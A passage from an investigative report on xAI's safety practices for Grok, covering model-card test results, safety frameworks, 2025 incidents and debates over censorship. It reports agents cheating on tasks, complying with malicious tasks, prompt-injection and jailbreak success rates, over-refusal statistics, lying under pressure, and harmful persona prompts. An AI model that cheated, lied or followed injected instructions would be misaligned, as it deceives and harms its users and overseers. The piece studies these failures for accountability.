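Mowshowitz called the claims about the two companies "straightforwardly false". He wrote that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and that SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team. He is a severe critic of Musk and cited no documents, but SpaceX's arrangements are publicly known. Its senior staff have included William Gerstenmaier, vice-president for build and flight reliability, who used to run human spaceflight at NASA.

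The Tesla example is weaker evidence against Musk's claim, because a health and safety team mainly protects factory workers and Musk was writing about the safety of the car. He may have meant that Tesla has no separate department that judges the engineers' designs. It might be true that neither company has a large safety department separate from engineering. But Musk wrote "no safety team", and that is wrong for SpaceX, which has flight safety and mission assurance specialists whose job is to judge whether a rocket is fit to fly.

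On results, Musk's claim is strongest for rockets. SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown hundreds of times with few failures, and NASA has relied on Dragon to carry crews to the International Space Station since 2020. But SpaceX has flight safety and mission assurance staff, so it is not an example of a company doing without them.

The claim about "the safest car" is harder to judge. Teslas have earned top marks in US government crash tests, but so have many other cars, and the agency that runs the tests does not rank cars within its top grade. When Mowshowitz asked four chatbots which car was safest, Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's own Grok picked Mazda and Claude picked Volvo, though chatbot answers are weak evidence about car safety.

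Musk has also said that Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, could make driving ten times safer and save 90% of the people who die on the roads. Tesla has never released data that would support anything close to this, according to Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026). A good crash rating would not show that the software is safe, because a car can protect its passengers very well in crashes that its own software causes. For a comparison with xAI, Tesla's software is more relevant than its cars' crash protection, because Grok is also software.

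The two companies' treatment of their own workers is another test of whether safety is everyone's job there. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX, including crushed limbs, amputations, electrocutions and one death. According to Claims Journal, some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense that the company was on an urgent mission. SpaceX did not comment at the time, but has since defended its record in court filings and elsewhere, and said it trains its staff extensively in safety.

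Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) counted 29 citations from the federal workplace safety agency against SpaceX, Tesla and The Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling firm, with fines totalling $713,114. The staff were arguing that Musk had conflicts of interest, and without the size of each workforce, their count does not show that his companies are worse than others. Reuters' finding is more troubling because the injuries had gone unreported. If everybody is responsible for safety but nobody in particular has to count the injuries, managers can easily miss a problem.

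The same Senate staff also listed $633,009 in fines for SpaceX's failures to follow launch requirements in 2023. The sum is trivial for SpaceX, but an outside authority wrote those requirements and could punish the company for breaking them. SpaceX needs a government licence to launch, and NASA had to certify Dragon before putting astronauts aboard on regular missions. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, but a federal agency investigates defects and can force a recall. In February 2026 no American agency had to approve a chatbot before its release. So even if SpaceX had employed no safety staff, outsiders who could refuse approval would have been checking its work. xAI had much less outside oversight. Musk leaves this difference out of his comparison and mentions outsiders only as people to be soothed.

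### Was the old department a fake?

In response to Musk's remark, Mowshowitz asked whether xAI's earlier safety team had been a fake, there to reassure outsiders. Mu's list of achievements gives the suspicion some support, because it includes a model card, which is written for outsiders, and a framework on the company's website, which is largely for outsiders too. But Mu also listed several rounds of safety training, which change how the model responds to dangerous requests, and a team that existed only for show would have had no reason to do that work.

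The safety team probably had little power, since it was two or three people at a company whose owner prized speed above all. Musk was the one person who could have given it more, so if he thought a weak safety department was worthless, he could have strengthened it instead of doing without one.

Some safety teams have no power, and outsiders are right to distrust them. A company can hire a few well-known researchers, publish their work and ignore their advice about the next release. Filling the posts in xAI's new job advertisements would give the company a safety team again, but it would not show that anybody listened to the new staff.

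### Shared responsibility and the power to stop

The idea behind Musk's slogan has a respectable history in engineering. At Toyota, any worker on the assembly line can pull a cord to report a fault, and the line stops if the team cannot fix it in time. The worker fitting a part often sees a defect first, while an inspector at the end of the line would find it only after the factory had built it into hundreds of cars. Safety departments can also do harm, because engineers who believe that a specialist will catch the dangerous cases may stop looking for them.

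This applies to software too. The engineers who built Grok's image editor knew better than anyone what it could do to a photograph, and as they wrote it, they could have made it refuse requests to undress people. A safety specialist brought in the day before release would have had to discover the problem, persuade the engineers that it mattered and perhaps delay the launch. Placing product safety engineers in the Imagine team, as described in the June advertisement, is a sensible way to avoid this.

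But Toyota's method depends on letting workers stop the line without being punished for it. The second source described a company where people survived by keeping quiet, and Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him shortly before he was due to present on AI safety to its leaders. If either account is accurate, xAI called safety everyone's job without giving employees that protection. Mowshowitz agreed that safety should be everyone's job, but added that the same is true of security, recruiting and controlling costs. Companies still employ people to look after each of these, because a duty everyone shares is easy to drop when a deadline is close.

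The investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is the best guide to what a safety department needs. During launch in January 2003, insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit to check for damage, but managers did not pursue the request. On 1 February the shuttle broke up while re-entering the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

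NASA had safety staff throughout. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that August found that they had attended the important meetings but stayed passive, and that their funding came from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. This is very nearly Musk's "fake department with no power", but the Board proposed the opposite remedy. It recommended a technical authority, independent of the programme's budget and schedule, that would control the safety requirements and decide on every exception to them. Managers under pressure to launch could then no longer exempt themselves from a rule.

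The US Navy had already tried something similar with its submarines. After the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson presents as a model in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has accepted, and another office checks that the builders did what they promised. Everyone in the programme also shares responsibility for safety and receives regular training on past disasters. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE.

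A company can usually undo a mistake with a chatbot, unlike one with a submarine. If Grok is rude to users on Monday, an engineer can change its instructions by Tuesday, and a formal board review of every such change would waste time. Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted in the WIRED article that handling problems quickly is often appropriate, but said there were some classes of problems "that you just can't handle on a just-in-time basis". Detailed help with a biological weapon is one, because withdrawing the model doesn't remove what a user has already learned. A sexualised picture of a real person is another once strangers have copied it. Somebody has to be able to stop a release before it causes harms like these, and that person's bonus or standing should not depend on shipping it.

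xAI has taken some steps towards this on paper. Its June framework makes an acceptable level of risk a condition for releasing a model to the public, and lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of an incident. The framework does not identify who decides that a risk is acceptable, or whether a risk owner can overrule the head of a product or Musk.

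## What checks Grok passed before release

The second source's "zero safety whatsoever" is partly a claim that xAI released its models to the public without any checks. One working check would make that false. When releasing a model, AI developers commonly test it for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse some requests, put filters around it, have somebody sign off on it, publish a report, and monitor what happens afterwards. By February 2026, xAI had documented the first three for its main text models. Its record on sign-off, reports and monitoring is patchier.

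Most of the evidence comes from xAI's own publications, and the company has an interest in looking careful. But these documents contain some unflattering numbers, and since January 2026 a California law has forbidden large developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A developer first needs to know what someone with bad intentions could do with a model. Testers usually switch off the safeguards for this, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

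xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing any such results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a report existed and got no answer. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the competing laboratory Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered whether xAI had run its tests properly. Dan Hendrycks's assurance that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" came without results.

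For six weeks after Grok 4's release on 9 July, outsiders had only Hendrycks's word that xAI had tested it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, then reported test methods and results, so he was very probably right that tests existed. The date does not show whether xAI ran all of them before the release, and only those run beforehand could have stopped it.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports test scores for both Grok 4 and the newer Grok 4.20. On a test of solving practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4 answered 55% of the questions correctly and Grok 4.20 54%, compared with 22% for human experts. On multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological weapons, Grok 4.20 scored 91% and humans 61%. xAI cautioned that these human scores probably understate what a real specialist can do, but it cited the results as its reason for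 filtering requests about restricted biology and chemistry.

xAI's reasoning about hacking was weaker. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk because it was no better than the best models already available from competitors. That would be reassuring only if those models were safe.

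Most of these were public tests by outside researchers, which are harder to rig than a company's own tests. Hendrycks coauthored the virology test. It is unclear whether xAI tested every model it should have. Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges that the company evaded EU testing for Grok Code 1.

### Refusals and filters

For Grok 4.20, engineers trained the model on examples in which it reasoned about the company's refusal policy. They then rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so that it wouldn't refuse everything unpleasant. To test this, they sent it several thousand forbidden requests in six languages and had a separate model judge whether it had helped. The requests concern serious crimes, including making or distributing CSAM, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

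In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 complied with harmful requests so rarely that the rate rounded to zero. Jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a refusal, raised it to 2% at most. The model was much less reliable as an agent, when it carried out tasks with software tools. It went along with 30% of openly malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment. xAI's summary of that result, that Grok "refuses most requests", is accurate but not very reassuring. In another test, attackers hid instructions in material that the agent had to read, and 33% of these attacks succeeded.

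Grok 4.20 was also easier to misuse than Grok 4 in one way. In an automated audit, xAI gave it system prompts that encouraged misuse, and it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributed the increase to the model following system prompts more faithfully. The weakness matters in practice because businesses that build products on Grok write their own system prompts.

The filters are the best-documented check from before The Verge's article. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, dated 17 November 2025, describes filters that reject requests involving biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and CSAM. That description closely matches the first source's remark about basic filters.

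"Zero safety" is therefore false for the chatbot, if the second source meant it literally. It is harder to refute for the image model, which he also mentioned. Grok 4.20 could use the Imagine tool to make pictures on X and Grok's website, but its card has no test results for pictures. None of the four filter categories would cover a sexualised picture of an adult.

### The limits that could stop a release

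A test is a check only if a bad result can delay the release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI and other AI companies promised to be open about their models' risks. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with example limits for eight tests (xAI, 2025). The limit for the virology test was a score of 15%, while the best models at the time scored about 35%.

These limits were placeholders, and the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". Grok 4 had been in training since about September 2024, according to a data disclosure that xAI attached to a later version. The draft therefore did not cover Grok 4, xAI's next big release. xAI promised an update within three months but took six months to publish it.

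The version of August 2025 was the first that applied to models on sale. xAI kept only two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI wrote with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- It must lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

The biology condition is sensible because it directly measures whether the safeguards work on dangerous questions. A model may know a lot of virology and still pass if it refuses to share that knowledge. But the Grok 4.20 card gives no figure for this condition. xAI wrote only that its filter refused "almost all direct requests" of this kind, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to the limit.

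The honesty condition is easy to check but much less useful. In MASK, testers question a model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, ask it separately what it believes, and count the cases in which the two answers conflict. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 27%, so both passed, as would a model that lied in 49%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of a model working against the people who control it. This is a good objection, because a model could answer MASK's questions honestly and still sabotage a task when unobserved, or fail many of them by playing a role the testers had given it.

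The August framework set no numerical limit for hacking. xAI relied on training its models to refuse hacking requests, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. xAI also reserved the option to release a model whose expected benefits outweighed the risks found by a test.

| Version | Numerical limits | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples for eight tests | Covered only models not yet in development |
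| August 2025 | Two | Applied to current models |
| December 2025 | The same two | Added reviews before release and periodic audits |
| June 2026 | None | Made acceptable risk a condition for release and dropped the exception for benefits |

xAI also softened some commitments between the draft and the final text. In the draft, it wrote that in an emergency it "would" tell the police, shut down a dangerous system and investigate afterwards. In the final text, from August, it wrote that it "may" do each of these.

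In the December version, which was in force when the two former employees spoke, xAI wrote that reviews before release included checking test results and whether the safeguards worked. xAI therefore had a written rule for the step they described as missing, but the document does not show whether anyone followed it.

Under the June 2026 revision of its framework, xAI also assesses whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, and promises a full assessment of its models at least once a year. But the revision is vaguer in practice, referring to "risk tiers" and safety margins without specifying any. It also drops an earlier promise to protect employees from retaliation for reporting that xAI is breaking the framework. State law still protects some of these employees, but the promise covered more kinds of complaints.

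A weaker version of the second source's claim still holds. In February 2026, xAI had two published conditions that a model had to meet, one about weapons and one about lying. Almost everything else that could go wrong with a chatbot used by millions of people, including racist abuse and sexual harassment, had no published limit.

### Changes that nobody stopped

The second source also said engineers pushed work straight to production and that for a long time no human reviewed it. Three failures in 2025 help test this claim. All began with changes to Grok's instructions or the code around them, rather than with the release of a new model.

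The first was the February change that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. Nolan reported that Igor Babuschkin, the cofounder who ran engineering, said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". This is the clearest on-record description of xAI's release habits by one of its own leaders, and it agrees with what the second source said a year later. Babuschkin still thought that "the system is working as it should", because the company let users read the prompt and reversed the change when they complained. Under that system, members of the public reviewed the change after its release.

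The second failure, on 14 May, was more serious. Grok began inserting claims about white South Africans into unrelated conversations, and also cast doubt on whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and said that somebody had bypassed its existing review of prompt changes. It promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

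If this account is accurate, xAI had some human review of prompts by May 2025, so the second source's statement needs qualification. But one person could bypass the review, as in February, and users again noticed before the company acted.

The third failure came within days of Musk's announcement on 4 July that xAI had "improved" Grok significantly. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. It repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter to Musk from sixteen members of Congress published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025). xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

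A few days later xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior". It said an update to code outside the language model had left Grok open to copying extremist posts by users. The code contained old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. These instructions had been live for 16 hours.

This time xAI did not blame a rogue employee. The update came less than eight weeks after the company had promised stricter review, so either it went through the new review or somebody skipped the review again. It quite possibly went through, because an engineer may see nothing wrong with a line that tells a chatbot to be blunt and contains no antisemitism. Finding the problem requires running the changed chatbot on a few hundred real posts and reading the replies. xAI's promise in May concerned who may change a prompt, and the failure in July suggests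 that the company still lacked a reliable test of what a change would do.

Musk presented Grok 4 the day after the "MechaHitler" posts made headlines. Users soon found that the new model looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When they asked for its surname, it searched the internet and answered with the "MechaHitler" joke it found. Nolan reported that xAI "tweaked the prompts" and published the details, so it kept that part of its promise. A researcher, Qian Zhang, told The Verge that a company "cannot just adjust the system prompt for everything that happens".

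The members of Congress asked Musk to say by 11 August which tests xAI ran before it updated Grok, whether any of them covered antisemitism, and which new checks it had introduced since May. The framework that xAI published on 20 August contains no test for antisemitism or any other hate speech.

All three failures happened in the first seven months of 2025, and they support the second source well for that period, at least for quick changes to the live product. They are poor evidence about 2026 and about new models, which take months to train and which xAI says it tests throughout training. In January 2026, Sulaiman Ghori said that nobody told him "no", which suggests that the habits lasted in parts of the company.

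SpaceXAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes part of a more orderly process. The company let an early version of the model look for ways to make Grok run faster. The model tried 297 ideas and submitted seven as pull requests, which are proposed changes that engineers can accept or reject. Three of the seven now run in the public chatbot. Some selection evidently took place, but the company didn't say whether people did it.

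### When the reports came out

A model card lets outsiders check the company's tests, and staff have to finish those tests before they can publish the card. It can't prevent harm by itself, and it loses much of its benefit if it comes out after the model.

Grok 4's model card was six weeks late, but xAI dated the cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 the same day it released the models, 19 September and 17 November 2025. Norman Mu, who counted the first model cards among his team's achievements, was still leading the safety team at the time.

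Mu and two other senior safety staff announced their departures in early December. The next model with a card was Grok 4.20. According to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, an article on the anonymous website ai-news-site-1ih.pages.dev, xAI opened a public test version on 17 February 2026, four days after The Verge's article. The card is dated 7 April, seven weeks after the test version opened, and in it xAI acknowledged that the model was already available to the public.

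The reports came out on time while the safety team had its leaders and fell behind after they left, which fits what the first source described. However, only one report was late, and a trial version may have changed before the final release. xAI had also given outside evaluators an early version to test, so some checking took place during development. California's law requires a report when a large developer deploys a new frontier model, but makes an exception for access meant mainly for developing or evaluating it. A beta open to ordinary users doesn't fit clearly into either category.

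The delay doesn't seem to have lasted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and the company published a card for it that month. Grok 4.6's card followed in August. By then the cards had grown from eight pages to about forty, and most of those pages were about how good the model was at coding, office work and engineering.

### Watching Grok after release

xAI has an unusual way of monitoring its chatbot, because Grok answers many people in public on X. In its framework xAI described this as an advantage that let it observe problems and respond rapidly. Public replies do make some failures very visible. "MechaHitler" would have been harder to spot in private conversations.

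But a warning system that depends on public embarrassment works only after someone has seen the harmful answer. It also misses most private use, and a user planning an attack would presumably not ask Grok about it publicly on X. xAI acknowledged earlier in the same framework that the privacy of ordinary AI use makes reports from outsiders less useful.

xAI's handling of private conversations is less clear. The December framework lists "real-time monitoring" among the ways the company may discover an incident. Four months later, xAI wrote in the Grok 4.20 card that it would continue to explore real-time safety monitoring to stop agents from helping with malicious tasks. The two passages may refer to different systems, but it would still be wrong to read the framework as describing a finished system for catching misuse.

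Common Sense Media is an outside organisation that reviews technology for families. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found in January, weeks before The Verge's article, that Grok could not effectively tell when a user was a teenager, a gap that monitoring should have caught. The website did not check ages, and the app accepted whatever age the user gave. Grok also produced harmful material with its "Kids Mode" switched on, so the safeguard xAI had built did not work.

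### The newest models

The Grok 4.6 card reports much more about refusals than the earlier cards did. These are its main results, as the share of harmful requests with which the model complied:

| Type of request | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
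| StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreaks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Risky hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |

Grok 4.6 also recognised and refused every dangerous request in the company's tests on biological and chemical weapons. It did somewhat worse than Grok 4.5 on self-harm, where a refusal counts as a failure if the model does not also tell the user where to find help.

xAI wrote most of these tests itself. On its hacking test, models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with between 22.8% and 35.7% of risky requests, so Grok looks far safer than they do. It may be, but xAI decided which requests counted as risky and could have trained Grok on similar ones, an opportunity its competitors didn't have. Five days after the card's original date, xAI corrected several results, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty. The corrections suggest that someone was still checking the results, but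 not early enough to catch the errors in the first version.

Three other details make the card harder to use. The honesty score is now 1.90%, but it cannot be compared with Grok 4.20's 27% because testers no longer count obvious role-playing as lying. The company also reported that Grok 4.6 was below its framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the public framework, revised six weeks earlier, contains no such figures. The extra filters for CSAM, self-harm and weapons run only on "some deployment surfaces", which SpaceXAI did not name.

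Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced an "entirely new safeguard stack" and called the model the strongest the company had tested at refusing and at resisting jailbreaks. The model let through 3.3% of risky hacking requests in a newer version of the company's own test. If the company's claim about the new safeguards is right, someone there spent a good part of the summer working on them, so the safety department was still active then.

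### Measurements by outsiders

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risks, gave xAI a D overall in both 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index. No company got better than a C+. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points out of 100 that December. Both indexes support the view that xAI was behind its main American competitors before the former employees spoke. However, they mostly grade what a company has published and promised, so a careful but secretive company would also score badly.

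Government involvement is harder to judge. xAI credited NIST, the US standards agency, with helping to identify the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that Grok's filters should block. The research organisation RAND and two biosecurity groups also helped. This was advice on designing a safeguard, and it doesn't mean the government tested the finished model. Senator Warren's letter of March 2026 cited press reports that government agencies had warned about Grok, so official contact with xAI did not amount to approval.

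The most recent outside figures come from Gray Swan, a security startup that launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%. This is a bad result for a model whose maker had advertised its safeguards. The result does not contradict the company's own figures, because refusing to help a hacker and working honestly for an ordinary customer are separate behaviors, and training can produce one without the other.

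The 50.9% cheating rate does not prove that SpaceXAI still had no real safety team. Google has one of the largest and best-known AI safety groups in the industry, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more often, in 62.8% of runs. Google had the same safety staff to call on for Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in only 8.0% of runs, about an eighth as often.

Many things besides the size of a safety team affect such a score. Developers train agents by rewarding them for finished tasks, and an agent can learn to fake completion if the scoring program doesn't detect it. A small, cheap model may get less corrective training than an expensive one. Safety staff may also have found the problem and argued unsuccessfully to delay the release. An outsider would need the company's internal test results and the record of who approved the launch to find out which of these happened, and SpaceXAI has published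 neither for Grok 4.7.

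## Sexual content, "unhinged" and safety as censorship

Some of Grok's missing limits were probably the oversights of people in a hurry. The second source thought that Musk wanted others gone. By his account to Field, Musk saw safety as "in a sense" a form of censorship and wanted Grok "more unhinged". Spelled out, the reasoning he attributed to Musk has four steps:

1. Safety measures restrict what Grok will produce.
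2. Restricting what Grok will produce is censorship.
3. Censorship is bad.
4. Therefore Grok should have fewer safety measures.

Musk is not known to have made the argument in this form, and the words "in a sense" allow for a milder view. But the argument is worth testing because much of it is right.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of refusals and filters, which exist to stop Grok from producing things, but not of much other safety work. Testing whether a model could help somebody grow a virus, or measuring how often it cheats on a task, takes nothing away from users. Safety work can even mean removing instructions. xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 on a set of instructions, which Willison (2025) copied to his blog. They included lines telling Grok to reply like a human and "keep it engaging", and deleting lines like these makes the model safer without forbidding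 it anything.

Whether a refusal counts as censorship depends partly on what the word means. The US constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains the government, not companies, and a user whom Grok refuses can still write the text himself. But that doesn't settle the question when hundreds of millions of people write and look things up with a handful of models. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, makes this point in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). If a model refuses political criticism, every product built on it may refuse too, and users may never find out why. "Censorship" is a fair word for that, but it fits badly when a user wants a sexual picture of a colleague, because the colleague has had no say.

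Few defenders of free speech accept the third premise without exceptions. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, called safeguards against incitement, CSAM and crime "both natural and necessary". They judge restrictions by whether the company defines them clearly and keeps them proportionate.

So the conclusion is too broad. The argument supports removing limits that block worthwhile speech, but it gives no reason to drop a filter for biological weapons.

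### The case against over-refusal

Evidence supports Musk's complaint about other chatbots. In early 2024, the same think tank found that most of the chatbots it tested refused more than 40% of its controversial prompts. They would often argue one side of a question but not the other, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. This hurts students who want to read the best case against their own opinions. It also gives a few companies quiet influence over which arguments people see.

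By 2025 refusals had become rarer. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested eight models on 64 lawful but contentious prompts about subjects such as abortion and colonial history. The models from xAI, Google and Meta answered more than 90% of them, and Grok 4 got full marks on this part of the test. Grok also ranked first overall for "free-speech culture", with 65.2% of the possible points against 60.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Much of its lead came from xAI's terms of use, which scored 11 out of 16, while no competitor scored above 7. xAI scored nothing for explaining how it had trained the model.

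The Oversight Board ran its test in March 2026, a month after The Verge's article. It asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws, such as Britain and Chile, and 34% of requests about places with restrictive ones, such as China and Thailand. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but wrote the flyer about Donald Trump. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where no law required the models to refuse, and warned of "censorship-by-proxy".

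Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyer requests, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. Musk can fairly claim that Grok is freer than most on political criticism. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash also refused none, and Google has a large safety group, so a company can leave political speech alone and still employ people to limit other things.

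Both studies mainly measured whether a model answered, not whether its answer was fair. In July 2025, Grok 4 readily answered political questions after looking up Musk's views on them.

Guardrails also have drawbacks unrelated to politics. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that they slow a model's responses, need extra computing and sometimes block harmless requests. He still thought xAI could have built one to check whether pictures showed children. Stopping CSAM justifies annoying a few people with a filter that wrongly blocks one holiday photograph in a thousand. The same error rate would be harder to justify in a filter for rude jokes.

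### Four kinds of limit

Musk's critics and defenders often argue about different things because the word "guardrails" covers limits with quite different purposes. Each kind of limit has both easy and hard cases.

**Opinion.** One of the Oversight Board's prompts asked for a satirical limerick "depicting or endorsing violence" against a leader. People have long mocked their rulers this way, and nearly all such verses are harmless, but a few might encourage an attack. In its rulings on Meta, the Board has protected harsh slogans against leaders but wanted Meta to remove posts that incite violence. A chatbot has less context than the Board because it doesn't know where the user will post the verse.

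xAI has had to draw this line itself. In February 2025, Grok told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. An American may lawfully say this about a public figure. But Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's engineering chief, called it a "really terrible and bad failure", and the company patched it, as Nolan reported. Evidently xAI did not regard every limit on opinion as censorship.

**Lawful adult content.** If an adult pays for Grok, wants an explicit role-play with an imaginary character and understands what he is buying, refusing him protects nobody in particular and treats him like a child. But Common Sense Media found in January 2026 that Grok could not reliably tell an adult from a fifteen-year-old boy. Checking identity documents would help, though every adult would then have to tell the company who he is before using a feature that most people prefer to use privately.

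**Harm to an identifiable person.** The craze for sexualised pictures on X may have started with people who consented. Gold cited researchers at Copyleaks, a firm that detects AI-made content, who found that makers of adult content had asked Grok for sexual pictures of themselves as advertising. Other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had never agreed. The two kinds of request can be worded identically, so a filter that checks only the request cannot separate them. Banning all such pictures would deprive adult-content makers of some convenient marketing, but allowing them all would do far more harm to the women who never agreed. A ban is therefore the better rule until a company can verify consent.

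Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a chatbot why the virus in her samples keeps dying. The answer could speed up useful work, but it could also help someone who wants to spread the virus. Refusing her harms legitimate research, but it isn't censorship in the sense that worries free-speech advocates, because the refusal has nothing to do with her opinions. xAI itself filters requests about restricted biology. A company could reduce the harm to research by giving wider access to laboratories it has vetted.

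The censorship argument is strong against the first kind of limit, respectable against the second, and weak against the other two. If Musk objected only to limits on opinion and on fictional nudity, the second source's summary of his view would be unfair.

### "Unhinged" as a product

The second source may have chosen "unhinged" because xAI already used the word. In February 2025, the company offered an "Unhinged Mode" and said on its help page that the answers were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", Nolan reported.

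xAI released a voice version to paying Grok 3 users the same month. It could scream, swear, insult the user and act out sexual scenes, according to AIN's *xAI releses an 'unhinged' voice mode for Grok 3* (2025), which drew on Ars Technica. The AI researcher Riley Goodside posted a video in which Grok imitated a scream, insulted Goodside and ended the conversation. Users could also choose a storyteller, a romantic partner, a meditation guide or a conspiracy theorist.

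An optional mode like this is easy to defend. Users hear the insults only if they ask for them, and an adult who enjoys being shouted at by a chatbot harms no one. SpaceX gave a similar defence in its *S-1/A*, an amended share prospectus from 2026, where it wrote that the modes were meant to give users "greater flexibility and control".

In the same passage, SpaceX named "Spicy" Imagine Mode and "Unhinged" Voice Mode as features that "present heightened risks". Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* explains that Spicy mode lets users make NSFW images and videos and that Unhinged mode is a combative personality. SpaceX listed explicit and misleading content, nonconsensual imagery, lawsuits and the loss of advertisers among the possible consequences. The passage shows that xAI designed these modes on purpose and that they were still part of the business three months after The Verge's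 article. It is not an admission of wrongdoing, because a company lists every danger it can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors cannot later sue it for hiding one.

The second source, however, accused Musk of trying to make "the model" more unhinged, which would affect everyone. The July 2025 instructions are better evidence for this than the optional modes, because they governed Grok's ordinary replies on X. Ashley St. Clair's account of messages in which Musk asked engineers for a more "based" Grok is also better evidence, though she did not give dates or say what the engineers changed. "Based" also suggests political defiance more than screaming or sex, so she and the second source may have been describing different things.

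xAI scripted Grok's behaviour in these modes, so it was not simply what remained after the company removed restrictions. Grok's website exposed the instructions for several of its characters, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes one that begins by giving the character an "ELEVATED and WILD voice" and calling it a "crazy conspiracist". xAI told that character to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. This may be entertaining as fiction, but xAI cannot defend it as an unfiltered search for truth, because it told the model which conclusion to reach.

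### The turn to sexual content in 2025

Siddiqui and colleagues set out the fullest evidence that xAI pursued sexual content deliberately. It begins in the spring of 2025, when xAI sent a waiver to its human data team, which oversees the hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's answers. The company warned these employees that sexual and violent material might traumatise them.

The waiver is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone has to look at sexual material to teach a model to refuse it, and content moderators at other companies see worse every day. The work staff did next is more telling. A manager said the team soon received a stream of sexual audio, including lewd conversations between people in Teslas and the car's chatbot, while training Grok to take part in such conversations. Another employee said the audio team regularly trained Grok on explicit talk, and sometimes on depictions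 of sexual violence.

xAI also changed its rules for labelling. Labels feed back into training, so a tutor who marks one sexual answer as better than another teaches the model to produce more like it. For this reason xAI had originally told staff to skip such material. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that rule, according to two people, one of whom worked on the image generator and heard that labelling AI-made nudes was now fine. A note from human resources told the human data team to ask job candidates whether they were comfortable with explicit material. A company does not normally recruit for a kind of content that it is trying to get rid of.

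On 14 July, less than a week after the "MechaHitler" posts, Musk announced animated companions for paying subscribers. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) describes two of them: Ani, an anime-style young woman, and Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda. In website code that the Post obtained, xAI instructed Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and to shout expletives when jealous. It also told her that she was always a little aroused and should not hold back from explicit material.

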